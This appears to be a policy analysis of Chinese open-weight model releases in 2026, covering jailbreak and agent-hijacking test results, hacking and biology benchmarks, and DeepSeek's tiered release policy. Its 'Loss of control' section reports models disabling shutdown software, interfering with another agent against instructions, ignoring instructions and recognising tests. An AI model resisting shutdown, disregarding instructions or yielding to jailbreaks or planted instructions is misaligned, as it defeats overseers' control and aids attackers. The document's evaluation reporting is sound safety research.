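Capability tests measure how much a model can do when it doesn't refuse, while safeguard tests measure how easily a malicious user can get its help. Capability matters more once the weights are public, because a competent attacker can train away the refusals. If one model refuses 95% of harmful requests and another refuses none, that attacker can soon make the first comply as often as the second, and will choose whichever is more capable. Weak safeguards still help malicious users who lack the skill or patience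 to retrain a model, and they suggest that the developer didn't try very hard to prevent misuse.

Much of the criticism of Chinese models is about safeguards. In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. When the testers used a common jailbreak, a trick for getting around refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

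CAISI also tested how easily attackers could hijack agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks. In a hijacking, an attacker plants instructions that divert the agent from its user's task. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely to follow these malicious instructions than agents built on leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login credentials. Remler cites the figure as evidence of a threat to American security. Hijacking harms whoever relies on the agent, which is a good reason for a bank to choose another model, but this weakness doesn't help a bioterrorist. The figure is therefore almost irrelevant to whether a government worried about mass harm should have stopped the release.

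Later DeepSeek models also had weak safeguards. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) found DeepSeek V4-Pro's protections brittle against requests about cyberattacks, terrorism, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. An updated version, V4 Pro 0813, did better in Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which DeepSeek commissioned but could not revise or veto. But its safety scores still fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 when attackers adapted their jailbreaks to it. Guardrails outside the model improved its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. People who run the downloaded weights without these guardrails therefore lose the most protection in biology, where a single success could do the most harm.

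### Hacking tests up to Kimi K3

The models that Chinese companies released before August 2026 were well behind the best American ones at hacking. In CAISI's 2025 evaluation, the best American model solved over 20% more cyber tasks than DeepSeek V3.1. That November, CAISI judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking to be only a modest improvement on V3.1.

In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on a set of 285 difficult hacking puzzles and estimated from a sample that it would solve 32%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 71% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved 46%. GPT-5.4 mini, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, also solved 32%.

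The tests of Kimi K3 matter most for judging Beijing, because their results came out on July 23, 2026, four days before Moonshot published the weights. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran the tests together and described them in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The first test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. The model tries to build an exploit, or working attack, for each flaw and earns credit for the stages it completes. K3 scored 32% and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 24%, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, which is running any code the attacker likes on the target. The strongest models did so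 for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

The second test simulated a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, K3 reached step 17, and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack a small, weakly defended company network by itself if someone directed it and gave it initial access. The simulated network had no one defending it and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a well-run company would be a harder target.

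UK AISI and CAISI switched off the safeguards around the American models for these tests. That was the right way to compare capability, but criminals can't switch off the safeguards around a model on Anthropic's servers. K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks, so it may be more useful to some criminals despite its lower scores.

One success in ten is also more worrying if attempts are cheap. The results didn't include K3's cost, but UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports costs for other models on the same simulated network. A full-length attempt cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although V4-Pro didn't get very far.

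Webster cites the K3 results in arguing that hacking had not yet moved Beijing toward control. The results support the view that K3 was below the danger point, if that point is close to the abilities that led Anthropic to restrict Claude Mythos in April. In hacking, K3 is more like the harmless model in the worked example than the dangerous one, so its release should only slightly raise the estimated probability that Beijing is indifferent.

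### GLM-5.3

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, is a harder case, and Webster's list of models whose risk Beijing found bearable doesn't include it. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reported that the model, announced in mid-August 2026, scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of reasoning about software flaws, compared with 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5 at its release. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, more than double its predecessor's result. In trials with outside experts, it found 2,436 verified flaws in 269 software projects, including Android, Windows and macOS.

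Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks and used the time for a safety evaluation with vetted security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The model has 320 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as K3, so many more people can afford to run it.

Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 and published the results in September. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that the model could build complete exploits without human help, as Mythos Preview could. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.3, so its view of the danger deserves some suspicion.

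But testers with less at stake also found a large improvement. CAISI rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Japan's AI Safety Institute found it more than twice as capable as GLM-5.2 at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). In tests by the security firm Irregular, the model completed three of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that this was Irregular's best result for an openly available model, though still behind the leading models.

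The most practical test involved the Firefox browser. Developers can publish the fix for a flaw before users receive the update, and an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw. According to *Open-weight models*, a page from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases. Each cost roughly $1,000, which many criminal groups could pay, and would require only one click from the victim.

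It is debatable whether this puts GLM-5.3 above the danger point. Z.ai's own ExploitBench score for the model is well below what the top American models averaged in July, and the model never completed ten of Irregular's 13 attacks. Defenders also had a head start. By Anthropic's count, the organizations it trusted with Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. If the software's owners fixed most of these, a model with similar skills could do less damage in September than in April. That head start doesn't help much against the Firefox method, because every new fix gives attackers another clue.

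Still, Anthropic had held back a model because it had this kind of ability, and a few months later Beijing let Z.ai give a similar ability to everyone. GLM-5.3 is a much better example than K3 for hawks who want to show that Chinese officials tolerate a serious danger of cyberattack. But it doesn't prove that those officials are indifferent to catastrophe, because an official could expect GLM-5.3 to cause more theft and disruption without expecting mass deaths, and could also value its help in finding flaws in Chinese software.

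### How far behind the open models are

Several groups have estimated how many months the best open models lag behind the best closed ones. They usually find the closed model that an open one matches and compare the release dates. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), for example, matched GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, in overall capability. Lee and Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (2026) gives the most recent estimate for hacking.

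| Source | Open models | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open models since January 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
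| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Estimates of how far open models lag differ partly because they rely on different tests. *How far behind are open models?* found, across 17 benchmarks, a lag of 8 to 10 months on those with private questions and 4 to 6 months on public ones. DeepSeek's own published scores put V4 Pro about two months behind, while CAISI's tests, some of them private, put it eight months behind. Developers can train for a public test, deliberately or not, so the private results are probably more accurate.

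A reasonable estimate for late 2026 is a lag of four to eight months in general ability and about six or seven in hacking. The general figure is less certain because its measurements date from spring and summer. It is also unclear whether the hacking gap is closing. UK AISI found that it had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months seen through most of 2025, but Lee and Barry's later figure comes from a different method. UK AISI also cautioned that its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

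There is no estimate here of how far Chinese models lag in biology or chemistry, and their lag in hacking is a poor guide. On two sets of difficult science questions, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74% and 90% in CAISI's tests, compared with 79% and 96% for GPT-5.5. It roughly equaled Claude Opus 4.6, which was about two months older. Exam questions are very different from laboratory work, and most strong models now do well on them. But V4 Pro was much closer to the best American model in science than in hacking, so Chinese models may trail least in the knowledge that matters for biological weapons.

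A lag also doesn't measure how dangerous a model is. Remler argues that the United States should judge Chinese models by what they can do rather than how far they trail American ones, because a model that can run a cyber campaign is a threat even if a stronger one exists. The same reasoning applies to officials in Beijing who want to know when to stop a release. If the lag in hacking stays at six or seven months, open models will match Mythos Preview around October or November 2026, and officials who tracked only the lag would see no change.

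### Help with biological and chemical weapons

Concordia AI's assessment is the most informative of these tests on biology and chemistry. It compared DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 with the previous V4 Pro, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The new DeepSeek model beat human baselines on some biology benchmarks, and Concordia thought it might make certain tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses easier for people who lack the knowledge to do them. The model also showed considerable knowledge of chemistry, but it wasn't the strongest in that field.

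Concordia found that the dangerous capabilities of DeepSeek's V4 Pro 0813 were below those of the best closed and open models in every area it tested. This is reassuring about DeepSeek but less so about open models as a group. In biology, for example, people can already download a more capable open model, and the finding that V4 Pro 0813 is fairly safe doesn't apply to that model.

To estimate the marginal risk, testers could give some novices the model and others only a search engine, then compare how well the two groups do on harmless laboratory tasks that require similar skills. A benchmark score can't replace this test, because people fail in laboratories for many reasons besides missing knowledge. A jailbreak rate can't replace it either, because it only measures how often the model answers, regardless of whether the answers help.

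The test results therefore don't establish whether the released models are below the danger point for biological weapons. They give officials no good reason for confidence, but they also don't show that officials released something they should have recognized as catastrophic. Kimi K3's reassuring hacking results don't settle this, because UK AISI warns that they support no inferences about other abilities.

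### Loss of control

The evidence is somewhat more reassuring about loss of control. Concordia found that V4 Pro 0813 had limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly over long periods. The model's attempts to rewrite shutdown scripts are disturbing, but a model that can't copy itself to another computer can do little to stop a person from switching off the machine.

A second Chinese group, Fangcun AI, found similar behavior in another DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash. The Beijing organization, whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 evaluations in October 2026 without funding or special access from DeepSeek. According to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), the model disabled shutdown software in 39% of tests after a warning that shutdown was imminent. When the testers told it to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2%. In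 another test, it stopped a second agent's program to free up memory, although it had been told not to interfere.

Fangcun's researchers attribute this to a drive to finish the task. The drop to 2% supports that explanation, because a model trying to preserve itself would be less likely to comply when asked. But the instruction only helps if each person who runs the weights thinks to add it. GLM-5.3, a stronger model, also repeatedly ignored instructions in Irregular's tests.

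Concordia and Fangcun both noticed that the DeepSeek models often seemed to recognize when they were being tested, so the models might behave differently in ordinary use. The finding that the models had limited ability matters more to a government deciding on a release. It fits the view that these two models were not capable enough to be dangerous, but it is weaker evidence about GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.

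### Known misuse

Remler makes the most direct claim of real harm, that Chinese AI systems "are powering cyber campaigns against U.S. infrastructure". The claim covers Chinese systems in general, including hosted ones. We would need to know who the attackers were to judge what the open releases added. If they worked for the Chinese state, they could have used the same models without a public release. Beijing also has little reason to regret such attacks, so they are weak evidence of how much it fears catastrophe. Attacks by criminals who had downloaded the weights would be better evidence that open release is dangerous.

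Attacks that use open-weight models are hard to document because no developer sees the requests. Investigators would have to find the model on an attacker's computer or guess from the style of the attack. A short list of proven cases would therefore be weak evidence that misuse is rare.

### What Chinese officials could have known

Chinese officials could easily have learned about the hacking risk in time. The American government posted the Kimi K3 results on a public website four days before the weights came out. For GLM-5.3, the information was available from Chinese sources. Z.ai published its own scores two weeks before the weights, and researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai universities and several Chinese security firms had helped test the model. If Z.ai and its partners obeyed the 2021 rule on reporting software flaws, officials should also have received a long list of the flaws GLM-5.3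 had found.

Published results on other risks came too late to affect the releases. DeepSeek released V4 Pro 0813 on August 13, according to *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813*, and Concordia published its assessment fifteen weeks later. News of Fangcun's findings came eleven days after the release of V4.1 Flash. CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 about three weeks after the model became available to download.

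Officials may have seen unpublished test results earlier, because CAICT's safety benchmark covers some of these risks and other state bodies may run tests privately. DeepSeek's promise to test before open release applies only to future models.

Officials who allowed GLM-5.3 therefore can't easily claim they didn't know about its hacking skills. Either they knew and found the risk acceptable, or they didn't look at what the company was advertising. It is more plausible that officials didn't know about the biological risks, but that is a weak excuse. Concordia tested DeepSeek's model through an ordinary programming interface, without access to its inner workings, and a ministry could have asked for the same results before the weights came out.

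## Who decides whether a Chinese model is released

When Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, Chinese law didn't clearly require any official to examine them first. The main rules cover services that people in China use, and a file on Hugging Face isn't obviously a service. Observers who say that Beijing "accepted" K3 may therefore be wrong to assume that officials decided to allow its release.

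### What the law requires before a launch

The most important rule is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration and six other agencies issued in 2023. It applies to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. If the service could shape public opinion or help people mobilize, the company must assess the service's safety and file the model through the Cyberspace Administration's provincial office. The filing includes the safety assessment, the company's rules for labeling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a bank of test questions. Officials can try the model before they approve it.

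By April 2025 the official registry listed 3,739 tools from about 2,353 companies, according to a research paper summarized on the website of the crypto exchange MEXC. Rejected applicants often get little explanation, so outsiders can rarely tell what officials objected to.

The 2023 measures exempt organizations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A company that only uploaded weights to Hugging Face, which China's internet filters block, would seem to qualify for this exemption. If a firm in Shanghai then built a public chatbot on those weights, it would have to file with the regulator. This arrangement makes sense for political content, because the regulator can punish the firm in Shanghai, but it does nothing about a user abroad or one in China who runs the model in private.

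The gap is narrower in practice than in the written rules. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai all run chatbots in China as well as publishing weights, so the regulator knows these companies and can make demands of them. Officials also had almost two weeks to try K3 as a hosted service. But a filing covers the chatbot with its filters on, and a model that passes might behave very differently without them. The paper that MEXC summarizes warns that exemptions for open-source AI could create risks of their own. It also finds the test of "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capacity" too vague for small developers to be sure whether they are exempt.

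The science ministry's ethics rules, in force since December 2023, apply at an earlier stage because they cover research. An organization that does ethically sensitive AI research must set up an ethics committee, and some projects need a second review by outside experts. The list of such projects includes AI that can mobilize public opinion and highly autonomous systems used where safety or health is at stake, but not AI that could help someone make a weapon.

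### The bodies with a say

At least five national bodies have some power over AI developers. They seldom disagree in public, so the interests in the table are inferred from each body's duties.

| Body | Main powers over developers | Probable interest in open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration | Approves public AI services and oversees the committee behind the AI Safety Governance Framework | Political stability, and few unsupervised models inside China |
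| Commerce ministry | Runs export controls together with the science ministry | Foreign customers, and leverage over other countries |
| Industry ministry | Steers industrial policy and receives reports of software flaws | Growth of Chinese developers and chipmakers |
| Science ministry | Funds research and sets ethics rules | Faster research and scientific prestige |
| National Development and Reform Commission, the state planner | Coordinates the AI Plus plan and guides investment in data centers | Cheap models throughout the economy |

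Four of the five bodies have an obvious reason to favor open weights. The Cyberspace Administration has the most reason to doubt them, but its main worry is what people in China read, and it has other ways to control that. Preventing a biological attack is not the main job of any of the five, so an official at any of them could reasonably assume that someone else was checking for that risk.

Policy advice also encouraged officials to see open-source AI as an opportunity. *开源大模型DeepSeek 实现三个“首次”*, a brief dated April 1, 2025 and hosted on a commerce ministry server, urged China to make full use of the open-source trend. It recommended moving faster on technology, adoption and the ecosystem to make AI cheap and widely available. The brief isn't necessarily the ministry's position, but it is the kind of paper an official would have read in the months after R1's release.

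By the summer of 2026, blocking a release would also have risked an official's career. To stop K3, an official would have had to tell superiors that China's most celebrated new model was too dangerous to release under a policy Xi had just endorsed in Shanghai, while letting the release go ahead required no action.

### Pressure outside the rules

Chinese officials can influence a company without a written rule. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's, and that the attempt failed and delayed the model. The next month the paper reported that the Cyberspace Administration had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering an Nvidia chip designed for China. The commerce ministry took the same approach in July 2026, when it met with Alibaba, ByteDance and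 Z.ai about foreign access to models.

These cases support Webster's premise that Beijing could have stopped a release, since a phone call would probably have been enough. They are weaker evidence about Beijing's concern over catastrophic risk. The two chip cases were about dependence on American technology, and officials can worry about foreigners getting China's best models without considering mass harm.

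Informal pressure also leaves few traces. Someone in government may have asked Moonshot to remove the hacking material from K3.1 Pro's training data, and outsiders would probably never hear of it. So the lack of reports that officials vet weights is only weak evidence that they don't.

### DeepSeek's policy of December 2026

The fullest public account of how a Chinese company decides whether to release a model is the 12-page summary of its risk policy that DeepSeek published on December 3, 2026. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) describes the summary in detail. The policy covers four risks: cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Manipulation means persuading or deceiving people on a large scale. Loss of control covers many behaviors, including a model copying or improving itself, resisting changes to its goals, seeking power, and building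 other AI systems, according to *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (赵, 2026).

For each risk, DeepSeek's testers must assess what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available protections can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Whether the protections are sufficient depends on how people will access the model, so the company approves hosted access and open weights separately. Before publishing weights, it repeats the tests with the server-side safeguards off.

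The testers then compare the model with the strongest downloadable model and the leading closed models, and put it in one of three tiers for each risk.

- L1 means the model is below the strongest open model. DeepSeek can publish the weights after its standard safety assessment.
- L2 means it matches or beats the strongest open model but is below the leading closed ones. DeepSeek must compare the risk with its "red lines", limits that the model should never cross. It must also apply protections, preferably ones that still work after release, finish the tests without safeguards, and consider releasing the model in stages.
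- L3 means it matches or beats the leading closed models. DeepSeek can't publish the weights unless the red-line analysis finds, and the company records, a sufficient safety margin.

*DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* traces the red-line categories to the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0, which Concordia AI wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory. If DeepSeek finds the remaining risk unacceptable, it can delay the release, switch to another version of the model, or remove the dangerous ability.

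Open weights in L2 and L3 also need approval from a new ethics committee, as Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) reports. The committee's members, of whom there are at least seven, including a chair and two vice-chairs, come from DeepSeek's management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. The company may also invite outside experts. The people who test a model must be independent of those who manage its release. No step in the published process requires a ministry's approval.

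### One model in three tiers

Suppose DeepSeek finishes a new model and its testers score each risk out of 100, with higher scores meaning more danger. The scores below are invented, and DeepSeek relies on expert judgment rather than fixed numbers.

| Risk | Strongest open model | Leading closed model | New model | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 55 | 78 | 60 | L2 |
| Chemical and biological harm | 70 | 75 | 76 | L3 |
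| Harmful manipulation | 50 | 65 | 40 | L1 |
| Loss of control | 30 | 45 | 28 | L1 |

The new model averages 51, slightly less than the open model's 51.25, so an overall ranking would make it look harmless. Because DeepSeek sets the tiers separately, the biology score is enough to block the release of the weights. The company could still offer the model on its website if filters reduced the biological risk enough.

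Now suppose DeepSeek removes material on pathogens from the training data and the new version's biology score falls to 66. The model is L1 in biology, but its hacking skills still put it in L2. The ethics committee would have to approve the release of the weights, and it might require that trusted security firms get them first.

Concordia AI's tests suggest that DeepSeek could have published its recent model V4 Pro 0813 under the new policy without asking the committee. Concordia found the model below the strongest open models in every area it tested, which would make it L1 in each. The model could help users find and exploit software flaws but couldn't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. Its attempts at covert manipulation were easier to spot than its predecessor's.

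GLM-5.3 would have been a harder case if DeepSeek had built it. Its CyberGym score, slightly higher than Mythos 5's, suggests L3 for cyberattacks, but its ExploitBench score suggests L2. L3 would rule out publication without a proven safety margin, while L2 would leave more to the committee's discretion. The experts who choose the tests therefore have a lot of influence over the tier. Outsiders will have trouble checking their work, because DeepSeek doesn't promise to publish its full analysis of the safety margin. DeepSeek does promise to use each new model's documentation to list the risks it tested for, summarize the results and explain why it released the model.

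### A bar that rises with each release

The tiers measure danger relative to other models, and other models keep improving. If DeepSeek publishes the model in the example, the highest hacking score among open models rises from 55 to 60. A later model that scores 59 is then L1 instead of L2. If Z.ai publishes a model that scores 72, DeepSeek can follow its standard procedures to publish one that scores 71. The least cautious developer can therefore determine how dangerous a model DeepSeek can publish under those procedures.

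The line between L2 and L3 moves as well. If the leading closed model's biology score rises from 75 to 80, a model that scores 76 falls from L3 to L2 without becoming safer. By December 2026 the closed models had well surpassed Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had held back in April. A DeepSeek model with Mythos Preview's hacking skills would now probably be L2 or even L1.

DeepSeek can defend this rule by appealing to marginal risk. If criminals can already download a model that scores 72, one that scores 71 gives them little. That is often true, but a new model can add danger by being cheaper to run, even if it is no more capable. The policy partly allows for this, since 程 reports that DeepSeek will record both the risk each model adds and its contribution to the total. Still, only L2 and L3 require a red-line analysis, so a model that would fail that analysis could qualify for L1 if a more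 dangerous model were already available.

If Chinese officials used a similar rule, their concern might never lead them to stop anything. The measured-risk reading holds only if officials also have a fixed danger point, or at least check the total occasionally.

### What other developers have promised

DeepSeek's policy is China's first frontier risk policy written specifically for open-weight release, according to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI*. If so, Alibaba, Z.ai and Moonshot had not published an equivalent before it.

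Z.ai had made an earlier and in some ways stronger promise. In May 2024, then named Zhipu, it was the only Chinese company among the 16 that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The signers agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, and to say what level of risk they considered intolerable. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risk below that level. In June 2026, 16 months after the deadline, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 without a published framework. Its two-week delay in releasing GLM-5.3's weights was a real precaution, but Z.ai hasn't said what result would have made it keep them private.

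Moonshot removed hacking material from K3.1 Pro's training data, the kind of protection DeepSeek prefers in its policy because it still works after release. Moonshot did this for one model, though, and the public doesn't know what the company would do about biology. Alibaba has kept its best model closed, most likely for revenue.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, also signed voluntary safety commitments organized by an industry alliance with close ties to CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank. They agreed to set up safety teams, have testers attack their models before release, and be more open about risks. By then, part of the state evidently wanted developers to test their models. The commitments set no level of danger at which a company would withhold weights, so the companies gave up little by signing.

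### Where DeepSeek's caution came from

DeepSeek might have written its policy because officials wanted it, because of foreign rules, or because its managers thought it wise. Parts of the text closely resemble European rules. The safety chapter of the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI lists four main "systemic risks": chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. DeepSeek uses the same term and nearly the same list. The code also calls for protection against unauthorized release, unauthorized access and model theft, and DeepSeek names the same three threats in the same order.

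DeepSeek has a practical reason to follow this code. The EU's AI Act applies to models offered in Europe wherever the developer is based, and its exemptions for open-source models don't cover those that pose systemic risk. Italy had already blocked DeepSeek's app over data protection in early 2025. Concordia AI, which DeepSeek hired to test V4 Pro 0813, was one of 20 organizations that the European AI Office chose in 2026 for a workshop on who should qualify to evaluate models that pose systemic risk.

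Other parts come from China. The science ministry's ethics rules require a committee of at least seven members with a chair and vice-chairs, and DeepSeek's committee has that size and structure. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, which helped write the red lines, is a state-backed institute. DeepSeek has also disclosed more when the government was paying attention. Chow's *DeepSeek sheds light on data collection for AI training* describes an earlier document, from a time when Beijing was tightening its oversight of the industry, in which the company explained how it filters training data and warned of false answers and abuse.

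But the ethics rules don't require a company to withhold weights, and neither does the European code, which lets each company decide what risk to accept. So DeepSeek's separate, stricter test for weights, the most distinctive part of its policy, was probably the company's own idea or Concordia's. Managers may simply have noticed what competitors were doing. 刘 reports that in November 2026 OpenAI said it had paused some internal training to meet its safety standards, and that Anthropic postponed training its next model until January. 刘 also doubts whether companies will keep such promises once safety conflicts with profit. If DeepSeek's current models are all L1, it hasn't faced that choice yet.

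DeepSeek most likely took much of the policy's vocabulary from European rules and the committee from Chinese rules, and decided for itself when to withhold weights. If so, the policy is at best modest evidence of what Beijing believes. A policy written for European customers is what the strategic reading predicts, and it could exist even if the government were indifferent to catastrophe. If the decision about weights was DeepSeek's alone, it shows that some people in Chinese AI take the danger seriously, but it doesn't show what officials think.

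Evidence that officials had asked for the stricter test would support the measured-risk reading much more strongly, because it would mean they were willing to lose a prestigious release over biological or hacking risks. Officials could also show that willingness later by requiring similar tests of Moonshot and Z.ai. Chinese regulators have often let companies try something before making it a rule, so a company's own policy could still become an official one.

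### If nobody decided

The Chinese government may have decided to accept open weights in general without deciding whether any particular model should be released. This fits the evidence well: Xi endorsed open source, several ministries had reasons to like it, the filing rules didn't clearly cover weights, and there is no public record of an official approving K3. If that is what happened, Webster's inference that officials found K3's risk bearable would not hold.

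This possibility weakens the hawks' argument too, because they would be inferring what officials believe from a release that no official considered. A leader could be quite worried about engineered pandemics and still run a system in which the internet regulator checks political answers, the commerce ministry tracks customer numbers, and nobody checks for pathogen risks. Governments everywhere have gaps like this, and they often close them only after an accident.

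But leaders are responsible for the gaps they leave open. When K3 came out, eighteen months after R1, there was still no published rule assigning any institution to check how a model's weights could be misused. Leaders who expected a catastrophe soon would probably have assigned that job, while leaders who thought the danger was several years away might well have left it for later.

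## How Beijing responded to stronger models in 2026

The Chinese government acted on part of the problem in 2026. Between April and October, it blocked a foreign takeover of an AI company, talked with leading developers about limiting foreign access, and drafted export controls that cover models as large as Kimi K3.

The readings imply different restrictions. Officials who feared catastrophic misuse would likely have started with the models most useful to an attacker and worried more about open weights than hosted access. Officials who mainly wanted influence would likely have protected open release and restricted whatever helped competitors catch up. Officials indifferent to catastrophic risk might also have restricted a great deal, because a government can limit access to technology for money or military advantage without considering terrorism. The fact that Beijing tightened its rules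 is therefore weak evidence of concern about catastrophe, and what it restricted and left alone is more informative.

### The alarm over Claude Mythos

Anthropic's decision in April to hold back Claude Mythos Preview worried people in Beijing. Two people familiar with later government meetings told Potkin, a Reuters reporter, that the authorities were deeply concerned that Mythos could exploit software flaws and that Washington might use it against China. State media expressed similar fears in public, as did Zhou Hongyi, the founder of 360, a security firm that sells to many Chinese government agencies and companies. Zhou concluded that China needed its own equivalent of Mythos.

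A government could be alarmed by a powerful AI model because a hostile state has it or because criminals everywhere may soon have it, and the two dangers require conflicting responses. If China were worried about the United States, it would want its own engineers to get an equally strong model quickly so that they could find the flaws in Chinese software first. Publishing the weights would help, since every bank and power company could then run the model on its own systems. If China were worried about criminals, it would want to keep such a model off the internet.

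Potkin's sources described fear of Washington, and Zhou's proposal addresses that fear. The alarm over Mythos may therefore have made officials more willing to let Z.ai publish GLM-5.3, which roughly matched Mythos 5 on one hacking test. If the measured-risk reading is right, a shock like Mythos should change Chinese policy. But one effect of the shock, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), was to prompt Chinese companies to seek their own versions.

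The alarm over Mythos makes it harder to excuse officials as inattentive. They knew by then that a model's hacking skills could make it dangerous, and they could have asked whether the Chinese models released that summer were dangerous for the same reason.

### Why Beijing stopped the sale of Manus

In the same month, the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planner, ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a startup founded in China whose AI agent attracted huge interest in the spring of 2025. According to *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026), in the magazine South Reviews, Manus moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore that summer, and Meta announced the purchase in December. Several Chinese ministries began investigating within two weeks of the announcement. In August 2026, Manus announced that it had ended the arrangement with Meta and become independent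 again.

A research institute at Fudan University complained that Manus had developed its technology in China, then shed its Chinese identity abroad before selling to a large American company. Potkin reports that the authorities also investigated whether other AI startups that had left the country had broken export control laws. Neither Potkin nor South Reviews mentions any danger from Manus's agent.

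The case shows how fast Beijing can act when it thinks China is losing something valuable. Moonshot ran Kimi K3 as a hosted service for eleven days before publishing the weights, and officials did not stop the release. The difference is partly legal, since officials had an established process for reviewing foreign investments but no comparable one for weights. But it also suggests that Beijing found it more urgent to keep a company out of American ownership than to check what a published model could do.

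Beijing was protective of Manus but let Moonshot give K3 away, and the two cases differed in what China's AI industry stood to lose. Meta would have owned Manus and gained its engineers, who would have built the next version for an American company. After publishing K3, Moonshot still had its engineers, its unpublished training methods and its next model. A government can therefore guard its AI industry closely and still be relaxed about weights, so the Manus order is weak evidence of how Beijing views catastrophic risk.

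### From a court journal to the commerce ministry

A more relevant proposal came in May, when Chinese legal experts held a roundtable on how to regulate open-source AI. Participants suggested three tiers, according to Potkin's description of a summary in an official journal of the Supreme People's Court. Developers of basic open-source tools would only have to file some information. More advanced technology would need a security review. Developers of the most sensitive frontier models couldn't release them publicly, or could offer them only inside China.

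This proposal is very close to what the measured-risk reading predicts, because permission would depend on the model and the limit would apply to open release itself. But "sensitive" could mean either that a model could help someone make a pathogen or that the army wants it. Limiting the strongest models to use inside China would also make more sense as a way to keep them from foreigners than to prevent misuse, unless officials trusted Chinese monitoring to catch any criminal who used them. The participants were legal experts giving advice, so their proposal is evidence that the idea was respectable in official circles, but not that the government had adopted it.

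Around the same time, the commerce ministry began meeting with developers. Three unnamed people cited in Potkin's July 7 story said the meetings had taken place over the previous month and that Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai had attended. Officials from the state planner also took part. Two sources said the participants discussed limits on the most advanced models, both closed and more open ones. One said officials also considered treating any leak or theft of proprietary AI technology as an offence under the national security law, and restricting who could fund Chinese AI startups.

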